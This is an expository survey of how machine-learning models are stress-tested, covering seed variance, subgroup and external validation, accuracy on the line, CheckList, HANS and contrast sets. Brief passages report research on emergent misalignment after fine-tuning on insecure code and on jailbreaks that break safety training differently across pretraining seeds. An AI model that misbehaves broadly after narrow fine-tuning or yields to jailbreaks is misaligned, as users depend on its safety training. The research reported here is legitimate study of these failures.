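Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet pairs of runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Accuracy can therefore be stable across runs while individual answers change. On another task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, pairs of runs disagreed 21% of the time, and the standard deviation in accuracy was 2.8 points. On one version of a textual inference task the standard deviation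 was 18 points, which suggests that some runs failed to learn the task at all, a problem that ordinary validation would catch.

The same unevenness appears within a single experiment on a much larger model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. This variation overturned five conclusions that had already been written down. Another behaviour ranged from 3% to 41%, but the written reasoning stayed entirely in Greek in all three runs, and its average length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The seed affected some properties much more than others, and finding out which required measuring each one separately.

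Researchers have also tested whether fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, did so consistently across seeds. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), however, found that different learning schedules did not lead to distinctly different solutions. Behaviour outside the training task mostly followed the loss on that task, and the gaps between runs shrank with more test responses. Some of the apparent variation between models in small evaluations is therefore noise in the evaluation.

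Large vision models often get very similar overall scores when fine-tuning is repeated. *MonoIR-RS* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on infrared satellite images. Average recall on held-out images from the same collection was 11.88%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports repeated fine-tuning of four chest X-ray models. The standard deviation in AUC was 0.001 or less for two of them and 0.014 for a third. That third model scored 0.616 in its original run but averaged 0.579 across three new seeds, so the original score was a lucky result.

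Again, models that performed consistently on one kind of test did not do so on others. *KALE* (2026) compares seven nearly identical training runs of a modified CLIP model. The standard deviation across runs was 0.10 for matching images and captions in either direction, but 4.3 and 5.3 for two tasks with artificial scenes, one of which was counting objects. The runs also differed in the lowest learning rate in the training schedule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed. Still, the contrast between tasks closely resembles the one between ordinary and pixelated photographs.

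Variation can be larger for properties that training does not directly reward. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* examines certified robustness, which is whether an algorithm can prove that no small change to an input would alter a network's answer. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8%, and the best and worst networks were 83% apart. An earlier study of accuracy on ImageNet across 50 seeds found a standard deviation of only 0.1% and a gap of 0.5% between the best and worst networks.

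### What retraining costs, and cheaper substitutes

Retraining K times takes K times as much compute as training once, and small values of K give rough answers. Assuming normally distributed scores, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true standard deviation, based on three runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Ten runs would narrow the interval to about 3.0 to 8.0, and 50 runs to about 3.7 to 5.5. Comparisons between methods are also imprecise with few runs. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), two versions of an image classifier differed by 0.03 points on average over three seeds, but the interval for the difference ran from about −1.8 to 1.7 points.

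Still, two or three runs can show that a behaviour is unstable, though not precisely how unstable. Even the low end of that interval, 2.3 points, was enough to cast doubt on small differences between single runs.

Most developers of large language models cannot repeat a whole pretraining run. Repeating only the fine-tuning is the obvious alternative, but it can badly understate how much the resulting models vary. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small language models. The pattern of prompts on which safety training failed correlated at 0.984 between models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but at 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed. The results from the five BERT pretrainings were consistent with this.

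Some researchers publish repeated pretraining runs that others can use. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs of the Pythia language models to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. To test whether a behaviour depends on the pretraining seed, a developer can fine-tune all ten models of one size and run the stress test on each. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger. The training runs were mostly very consistent, but there were some outliers, and a developer with only one run cannot know whether it is an outlier.

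Another option that takes little compute is to freeze a large model and train several small add-on networks, called adapters, with different seeds. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) combines these adapters into one. When the individual adapters varied a lot, the combination typically performed about as well as the best of them. When they varied little, the combination gained less. Averaging can cancel differences between adapters, but it can't remove a shortcut that they all take from the frozen model.

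Developers who already know what behaviour they need can build it into training and leave less to chance. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Doctors expect the chance of survival to fall, or at least not rise, as the cancer stage goes up and everything else stays the same. Two kinds of model trained on these data broke this rule in different ways. Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians about which features should have such a one-way effect, then trained models that had to respect the answers. The constrained models lost no predictive performance, as one would expect in an underspecified problem, where some predictor with the right behaviour scores as well as the others.

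A developer who cannot train extra models can still run every stress test on the one predictor that people will use. Retraining shows how reliably a pipeline produces a certain behaviour, but only testing a particular predictor shows whether it has that behaviour. The results apply only to that predictor. When the developer retrains it on next year's data, the new predictor may have a different weakness despite the same held-out score, so the developer needs to run the tests again.

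## Scores by subgroup and under shifted data

A developer can run two kinds of stress test on a finished predictor without altering any input. One is to break the held-out score down by subgroup, and the other is to score the predictor on data from another source. Koh and colleagues describe both with one formula, which treats data as a mixture of domains such as hospitals, regions or groups of people:

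P = Σ q_d P_d,

where P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the data. In a subpopulation shift, the domains stay the same and their shares change. In domain generalization, the predictor has to work in domains that supplied no training data, such as a new hospital.

### Worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

For a subgroup test, the tester sorts the examples into groups, or strata, and computes the accuracy a_g in each group g. Overall accuracy is the weighted average Σ q_g a_g, where q_g is the share of examples in group g. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest a_g. If the shares change but the data inside each group do not, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a useful lower bound, but only for the groups that the tester measured.

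Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies land use in satellite images. Its accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, its worst region.

Researchers often use Waterbirds to study the problem. Sagawa and colleagues introduced this artificial dataset in 2019, made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, most landbirds have land behind them and most waterbirds have water, so a predictor can do well by using the background. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups.

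The table gives invented results for 1,000 held-out pictures, mixed in roughly the same proportions as the training set.

| Bird | Background | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 730 | 726 | 99.5% |
| Landbird | Water | 40 | 32 | 80.0% |
| Waterbird | Water | 220 | 211 | 95.9% |
| Waterbird | Land | 10 | 4 | 40.0% |
| All | | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |

The predictor's average accuracy is 97.3%, but it gets most waterbirds on land wrong. Splitting the pictures by one feature at a time would not have revealed this. Accuracy is 93.5% on all waterbirds and 98.6% on all pictures with a land background, because the ten failing pictures are a small part of both groups. To find such a failure, the tester has to split the pictures by label and suspected shortcut together. Accuracy is lower for both kinds of bird when the background does not match, as expected of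 a predictor that relies on the background.

### Missing labels and small groups

Filling in such a table requires labeling the background of every picture. Delzer and Bender note that such labels are rarely available and that adding them by hand is often infeasible. A developer must also already suspect that the background matters. Some software, covered in a later section, searches for failing groups automatically.

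For some shortcuts, nobody knows which features to record. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which AI systems could predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, using features that people have so far been unable to see.

Even with perfect labels, the group that matters most is often tiny, because a strong spurious correlation leaves few examples that break it. If a model gets four out of ten examples right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 17% to 69%. To measure an accuracy near 40% to within five points, the tester would need about 370 pictures of waterbirds on land. If these make up 1% of the data, the tester would have to collect about 37,000 held-out pictures. The maker of an artificial dataset can add examples by pasting more birds onto land backgrounds,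 but a hospital that needs more examples of a rare group has to find more patients.

The lowest measured score among many small groups tends to understate the accuracy of the worst group. If a predictor is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups and the tester has 50 examples from each, the lowest of the 20 measured scores will be about 81.5% on average. Chance can also mislead a developer who uses worst-group accuracy to choose between models. Delzer and Bender found that having too few minority examples in validation sets made model selection and tuning unreliable.

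### Corrupted pictures, new photographs and other hospitals

The easiest way to get labelled data for a shifted test is to corrupt images that already have labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and pixelation, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. Testers can plot the results by severity to see where accuracy starts to fall. Two classifiers that do equally well in light fog may score very differently in thick fog.

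Corruptions of this kind isolate one change at a time, which Koh and colleagues consider an advantage. They add that robustness to synthetic changes does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. A model can handle corrupted images well and still do badly on a different dataset. They also cite a training method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

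Testers can instead collect new data under different conditions. For ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, people photographed household objects in their homes, following instructions that varied the background, the viewpoint and the object's rotation. A chair might lie on its side. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did much worse on these photographs. The photographs depart from several habits of ordinary photography at once, so the overall drop does not show which of those habits a classifier depended on.

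A model may also score lower on new photographs because of small, unintended differences in how they were collected. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) discusses test sets whose makers copied the original collection process of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The makers changed nothing on purpose, but small differences in collection still lowered accuracy substantially. People do about equally well on the old and new versions of CIFAR-10. To measure the effect of unusual backgrounds, it would therefore help to also collect some photographs with ordinary backgrounds for comparison.

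In medicine, the usual shifted test is external validation, which scores the model on data from another hospital or instrument. The results can be hard to interpret. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, trained a model on chest X-rays from Maryland and tested it on X-rays from Spain. Its AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.74 for nodules and from 0.73 to 0.60 for infiltration, but rose from 0.73 to 0.83 for pneumonia and from 0.82 to 0.91 for consolidation. The model was the same in both countries, so the patients, the images or the labels must have differed. Cohen and colleagues mention unreliable labels as a possible explanation.

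### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The best-known hospital shortcut comes from a 2018 pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, who pooled chest X-rays from hospitals where pneumonia was common and hospitals where it was rare. According to Delzer and Bender's summary, the model based its predictions on image markers that differed between hospitals instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

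A model can score well above chance on pooled data by recognising only which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 30% of the first hospital's patients and 1% of the second's have pneumonia. The model gives every patient from the first hospital the same high score and every patient from the second the same low one. The first hospital accounts for 97% of the 310 sick patients, and the second for 59% of the 1,690 healthy ones. Counting ties as half, the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one 78% of the time, so its AUC on the pooled data is 0.78. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing, so scoring the hospitals separately would expose the shortcut.

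In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found similar problems in models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Developers had often taken the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The models did well on held-out X-rays but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues warned that even a good external score would not have proved the models sound, because some shortcuts also work on external data.

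In the earlier example of scans with printed tags, the tag was right 95% of the time at the first hospital and the shadow 90%. Suppose that a second hospital also sends most of its sick patients to the machine that prints the tag, and that the tag is right 92% of the time there and the shadow still 90%. The predictor that follows the tag then scores higher in external validation than the one that follows the shadow. It would do so at any hospital where the tag matched the diagnosis more than 90% of the time, if the shadow's accuracy stayed the same.

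Question-answering models provide evidence that datasets do share shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on SQuAD, a popular set of questions, to answer by copying words from a passage. They tested for five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to where the question's words appear in the passage. For each shortcut, they divided the SQuAD validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and measured how much accuracy dropped on the second group. They then ranked the models by reliance on shortcuts and compared this ranking with the rankings from five outside datasets.

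The outside datasets differed greatly in usefulness. Štefánik and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking by average reliance on shortcuts had a τ of 0.75 with the ranking on a dataset of news questions, but only 0.09 with the ranking on NaturalQuestions. SQuAD's own validation set gave 0.70, so the ordinary held-out score was a much better guide to shortcut reliance than scores on some outside datasets.

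Štefánik and colleagues also trained new models on the outside datasets and found that these models used the same kinds of shortcut. The models trained on two of the datasets relied on shortcuts about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD. Shared shortcuts cannot fully explain why some datasets are poor tests, because TriviaQA, one of those two datasets, was among the best at exposing shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting may make some datasets poor tests.

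### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Subgroup scores are especially hard to interpret for attributes such as age. A model may miss more disease in old patients because it uses age as a shortcut, or because the disease is harder to see in them. Checking whether the model's internal features contain information about age does not show which explanation is right, since a model can encode age without using it as a shortcut, and age can be legitimate evidence of disease.

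In 2023, Brown and colleagues proposed shortcut testing, an experiment on the training process. They start with a network in which a shared set of layers feeds two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for age. Training on the age output can push the shared layers to encode more information about age, and reversing the sign of that training signal pushes them to encode less. Varying the signal's sign and strength produces a series of models that differ in how strongly they encode age.

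The tester measures how well age can be predicted from each model's frozen features and how much the model's diagnostic errors vary with patients' age. If the gap between age groups widens as the age encoding gets stronger, that is evidence that the encoding contributes to the gap. If the gap stays the same, it probably has another cause, such as the patients or the labels. The tester must also check overall accuracy, because a gap can close when the model gets worse for everyone.

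Shortcut testing requires age labels and many training runs, and its result applies to a family of models, not only the one a hospital has bought. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods of this type do not give developers information they could use to reduce the shortcut. It also argues that tests on shifted data can reveal gaps between subgroups but not the image regions that cause them.

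### Accuracy on the line

A more basic objection is that shifted tests may be largely redundant. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many shifts the points lay very close to a straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line. If this held for every shift, a developer could expect the model with the best held-out score to be the best on shifted data too.

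The line appears after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% becomes about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. On this scale, R², the share of variation that the line explains, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet classifiers tested on a newly collected version of the dataset. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. Changing the training set size or training time moved models along the line but seldom off it.

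Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which such a line must appear. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their width by γ, and it also moves the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy),

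with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, classifiers with held-out accuracies of 95% and 90% score about 88% and 82% after the shift. Both lose accuracy, but the better one stays ahead.

The line depends largely on the data shifting in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random shift rarely aligns with the features a classifier uses. But when a shortcut stops working, the data change in a feature the classifier learned to use. Miller and colleagues note that the line can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A failing shortcut can have a similar effect without an adversary.

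### Shifts where the line vanishes or reverses

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions to this pattern. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Some corruptions also broke the pattern. When Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44, but this rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures. The lack of a linear relationship therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut, since the statistical form of the added noise can be enough to remove it.

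Higher accuracy on familiar data can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) returned to the tissue slides with ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed. They retrained each network's last layer with ten further seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, classifiers with higher accuracy at familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. The effect was small among these classifiers, but became obvious when the team added 24,000 more from a method that pushes models to use different features.

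Teney and colleagues found inverse relations in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. They think earlier studies missed such cases because of how those studies selected models. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled the ten networks, a vertical band replaced the downward trends. A study that keeps only the models with the best held-out accuracy cannot find one that has lower held-out accuracy but does better elsewhere. Teney and colleagues do not claim to know how common these trade-offs are.

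In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many datasets meant to test reliance on spurious correlations contain no shift that makes those correlations harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift can reliably expose such reliance, and show that accuracy on the line should disappear when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show accuracy on the line. In the revised abstract, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the circumstances in which data are collected.

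The hospital tag example fits this argument. In the second hospital, where the tag was right 92% of the time, the tag predictor beat the shadow predictor, as it had in the first. The predictor with higher held-out accuracy therefore also had higher external accuracy, even though it did not use the shadow. In a hospital where the tag is right only 70% of the time, the tag predictor scores 70% and the shadow predictor still scores 90%, so the predictor with higher held-out accuracy has lower external accuracy.

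Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a correlation can help a model on average and still harm many people. This answers the possible objection that a correlation which keeps working under realistic shifts is not really spurious, so a model may as well use it. They trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality and tested them on X-rays from a source that supplied no training data. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new source was 0.86. They then used an optimisation method, OODSelect, to look for images on which this relation reversed, and found 55,000 of the 71,433 images on which the correlation was −0.60. The remaining 16,433 images must have produced the upward trend in the total.

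Because a search for images that give a negative correlation will tend to find some, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one set of models and computed the correlation with others. The correlation stayed negative even when the two sets had entirely different architectures. It remained positive for randomly selected images and was close to zero for the images that models most often got wrong. The subset with a negative correlation ranged from most of the chest X-rays to 6% of a collection of sketches.

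These controls make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not identify the shortcut. Wrong labels could produce some of the same pattern, because a better model is more likely to give the correct diagnosis and be marked wrong for it. There is some clinical evidence, since models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest). For most of the other datasets, nobody has the records needed to say what the selected images have in common. The abstract of the published version claims only that pooling different kinds of example can produce the line, not that it usually does.

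### Why retrained copies need not follow the line

A line across thousands of models may seem to contradict the results for retrained networks, whose held-out scores hardly predicted their scores on stress tests. Both can be true because a correlation depends on how widely the models differ. Let s be the standard deviation of held-out accuracy across a set of models, b the slope of the line, and r the typical distance of a model from it, measured in shifted accuracy. Then

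R² = b²s² / (b²s² + r²).

A rough illustration on the plain accuracy scale uses b = 1 and r = 2.4 points, the spread of the 50 retrained ImageNet networks on pixelated photographs. For varied models whose held-out accuracies have a standard deviation s of 15 points, R² is 0.98 and the plot shows a clear line. For the retrained networks, s was only 0.11 points on ordinary photographs, so R² is 0.002. The line and the scatter around it are the same in both cases, but the retrained networks' held-out accuracies are too close together for the slope to show.

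On a plot of this kind, the retrained copies form the vertical band that Teney and colleagues associate with underspecification, because a new seed mostly moves a model up or down. But differences between seeds do not account for every departure from the line. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, and accuracy at the new hospital still varied widely among models with similar held-out scores.

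## Changing one feature of the input and comparing the answers

Tests that use subgroup scores or shifted data compare a predictor's results on different examples, so any other difference between the examples can affect the comparison. A contrastive test, such as the experiment with inked moles, avoids most of this uncertainty because the two versions of an example differ only in the edit.

### Matched sets and the flip rate

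A contrastive test has five steps:

1. Name the suspected cue and the contract it would break, such as "The city named in a hotel review does not affect whether the review is positive."
2. Write an edit that changes only the cue, such as replacing one city's name with another.
3. Work out the correct answer for each edited input without looking at the predictor's answers.
4. Run the predictor on the original and edited versions.
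5. Compare the answers within each matched set, meaning an original input together with its edited versions.

For pair i, let xᵢ be the original input and xᵢ′ the edited one. Let f(x) be the predictor's answer and p(x) the probability it gives to one chosen class, such as "positive". Over n pairs,

flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ)],

mean change = (1/n) Σ (p(xᵢ′) − p(xᵢ)),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. A set with several edited versions counts as a flip if any of them changes the answer.

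The table shows invented results for five hotel reviews. The predictor answers "positive" when p is above 0.5.

| Pair | Correct answer | p, original city | p, new city | Result before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.93 | 0.90 | Right, right |
| 2 | Positive | 0.62 | 0.41 | Right, wrong |
| 3 | Positive | 0.40 | 0.66 | Wrong, right |
| 4 | Negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | Right, right |
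| 5 | Negative | 0.20 | 0.15 | Right, right |

The city's name changed two of the five answers, a flip rate of 40%. Accuracy is still 80% for both versions because one review went from right to wrong and another from wrong to right. The mean change in probability is zero because the increases and decreases cancelled. A tester can prevent this by averaging the absolute changes, which gives 0.12 here.

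Suppose there are only two possible answers, and of n pairs, b go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right. The flip rate is (b + c)/n and accuracy changes by (c − b)/n, so the change in accuracy cannot be larger than the flip rate. In the ink experiment, the 41 extra false alarms mean that at least 38% of the diagnoses of benign moles flipped, and more if the ink also turned some false alarms into correct answers. Significance tests for pairs, covered in a later section, also use b and c.

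A plain flip rate counts a change in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 as a failure, even though the probability barely changed. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models, in *Beyond Accuracy*. They count a failure only if the answer changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.

### Whether the answer should stay, move or change

The tester has to decide in advance how the edit should affect the model's answer. In an invariance test, the edit leaves the correct label unchanged, so the answer should stay the same. If the answer changes, it depended on the edited feature, provided that the edit changed nothing else important.

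In a directional test, the tester knows which way the output should move but not how far. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and checked that the predicted sentiment did not become more positive. If it did, the model had handled the added sentence incorrectly.

An answer-changing test edits the evidence that determines the correct answer, so the edited input has a different correct answer. If the predictor still gives its old answer, it did not use that evidence or gave it too little weight. Tests that alter mathematics problems, covered in a later section, can work this way.

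The correct answer after an edit can depend on where the tester makes it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned to judge whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not have changed the answer, but it did for BERT on 11.8% of pairs and for RoBERTa on 9.4%. When the name was replaced in only one question, the models should have judged the questions to be different, but BERT failed to do so in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%. An invariance test, which checks only that the answer stays the same, would have missed these more frequent failures.

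A predictor that gives every input the same answer passes all invariance tests, since its flip rate is zero. It also passes the directional tests used by Ribeiro and colleagues, who count a failure only if the score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1. An answer-changing test catches it, since one answer cannot be right for both versions of the input.

One fairness test changed the group named in sentences such as "I am a black woman", and three commercial sentiment models rated every version neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that this does not mean the models are fair, only that they are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test. A BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews failed, always rating these sentences negative for some groups, including black and gay people, and positive for others, including Asian and straight people.

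### Metamorphic testing and CheckList

Invariance and directional tests can be run without knowing the correct answer to the original input. Software engineers had already developed the same idea for programs whose correct output is hard to know, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. A tester may not know the exact sine of 1.3, but can check that a program returns the same sine for 1.3 and π − 1.3. The required relation between outputs is called a metamorphic relation, and checking it is called metamorphic testing. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) cites a 1998 technical report by Tsong Yueh Chen, Siu Cheung and Siu-Ming Yiu as an early source on the method.

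Ribeiro and colleagues based CheckList's invariance and directional tests on metamorphic testing. They added a third type, the minimum functionality test, modelled on the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces of code. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples of a single behaviour. To write many examples, the tester uses a template with slots for, say, a negation, a positive verb and a noun. Ten words for each of the three slots produce 1,000 sentences.

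CheckList also helps testers decide what to test. They fill in a grid whose columns are the three test types and whose rows are capabilities such as vocabulary, negation, names and the order of events.

In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment models sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, using invariance and directional tests on unlabelled airline tweets. Changing a place name produced failures in 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of tweets, respectively. Adding a random web address or user name produced failures in 9.6%, 13.4% and 24.8%. Google's model rated 34.6% of tweets as more positive after a clearly negative phrase was added. On template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three models failed at least 90% of the time.

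A subgroup score would not have predicted some of these failures. The BERT model trained on film reviews was right on 91.5% of the held-out reviews that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the template sentences with a negation at the end. RoBERTa was right on 93.9% of those reviews and failed 7.2% of those template sentences, but its failure rate rose to 30.2% on a template where neutral words separated the negation from the word it applied to. These rates show which constructions a model handles badly, but they do not estimate how often it fails on real reviews, because each template repeats one construction.

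CheckList also helped people who already tested their models. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment model had in-house tests for negation and years of customer reports, but still found many new bugs in a session of about five hours. In a separate experiment, 18 language researchers and engineers each spent two hours testing a BERT model. Those who worked without help found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those who had only CheckList's list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had its templates found 6.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling people what to look for.

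### HANS and three rules for sentence inference

In 2018, Naik and colleagues published stress tests for sentence inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. In one test, they added the words "and true is true" to the second sentence. This doesn't change the correct answer, but it reduces the share of words the two sentences have in common, so it tests whether a model relies on shared words.

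McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, approached the same suspicion from the other side, with sentence pairs in which the shared words are misleading. They suspected that models had learned three rules. According to these rules, a sentence implies

- any sentence made up of its words,
- any unbroken run of its words, or
- any complete phrase or clause inside it.

The training data favored such rules. In MNLI, a standard dataset of almost 393,000 training pairs, 2,158 pairs supported the rule about shared words and 261 contradicted it, so the rule was right about 89% of the time when it applied. About half of the exceptions had a negation only in the first sentence, so a model could learn to handle those by detecting words like "not" and still apply the rule otherwise.

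McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 templates, with 1,000 pairs from each. Each rule gives the right answer on pairs from half of its templates and the wrong answer on pairs from the other half. For example, "The judge near the student sang" contains the words "the student sang" but does not imply that the student sang. The table averages the published results over the three rules.

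| Model | MNLI test accuracy | HANS, rule is right | HANS, rule is wrong | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA, ignores word order | 72% | 99% | 2% | 50% |
| ESIM, reads words in sequence | 77% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN, uses a grammatical analysis | 67% | 95% | 6% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% | 55% |

The models almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first, so their overall scores resemble those from guessing. BERT got every pair wrong when the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, as when "The doctor saw the lawyer" becomes "The lawyer saw the doctor".

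The HANS sentences are harder than MNLI's, but the difficulty does not explain the pattern. Online workers averaged 76% on HANS, and their accuracy was about the same whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%). Three people trained in linguistics averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, making it about 8% larger. The retrained BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy stayed about the same. Part of this success was specific to the templates. When they left passive sentences that do imply the second sentence out of the added data, BERT got every pair of that kind wrong. They also tested BERT on a separate dataset of sentences comparing two things. On pairs in which the second sentence did not follow, the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but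 only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

The HANS and CheckList figures do not describe current language models, which are far more capable. Both test suites have also been public for years, and the retraining experiment shows that a model needs little practice on the templates to pass. A tester who wants to know whether a new model follows one of the three rules should write new templates.

More recently, Chen and Besenk deleted random words from inputs to Qwen2.5, a small 2024 model with half a billion parameters. They compare this test to CheckList's invariance tests. Between 0.9% and 2.6% of the deletions changed the model's answer and also passed automatic checks of meaning and fluency. These figures are not directly comparable to CheckList's, because CheckList's tests used other edits and had no such checks.

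### Contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data

Templates make clean edits easy, but their sentences are artificial. Two other projects had people edit real examples so that the correct answer changed. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the people who create a dataset do this themselves, since they know best what it should measure. They make small, meaningful changes to test examples, usually spending one to three minutes on each. They do not consult a model as they work, because that would tailor the edits to one model's weaknesses.

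Gardner and colleagues created contrast sets for ten language datasets and tested a strong model of the time on them. Its score fell on all ten. It dropped from 79.9 to 54.2 on questions that require arithmetic on a passage, and from 93.8 to 84.2 on film reviews. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, with no one answering examples they had edited. Their accuracy on film reviews was almost the same on the original examples (94.3%) as on the edited ones (93.9%). On a dataset that requires working out whom a passage refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's drop there may be because the edited examples are harder.

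Contrast consistency is the share of matched sets in which the model gets every version right, including the original. This is harder with larger sets. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every version right in 64% of sets of two but only 41% of sets of four. Consistency scores from datasets with different set sizes are therefore not comparable.

Consistency can still reveal a failure that separate accuracies hide. One dataset tests grammatical analysis with ambiguous phrases. In "I ate soup with a spoon", the last phrase describes the eating, but in "I ate soup with noodles" it describes the soup. The parser was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited versions. If its errors on the two versions were independent, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. This would be expected if the parser usually kept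 the same analysis regardless of the last phrase, and Gardner and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used a similar method to change training data as well as to test models. They define a feature as spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. They paid online workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

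A recurrent neural network trained only on the original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. Trained only on revised reviews, it scored 62.5% on originals and 89.1% on revised reviews. Trained on both, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews. BERT's accuracy fell less on film reviews, but its accuracy on sentence inference fell by more than 30 points when the editors rewrote the first sentence.

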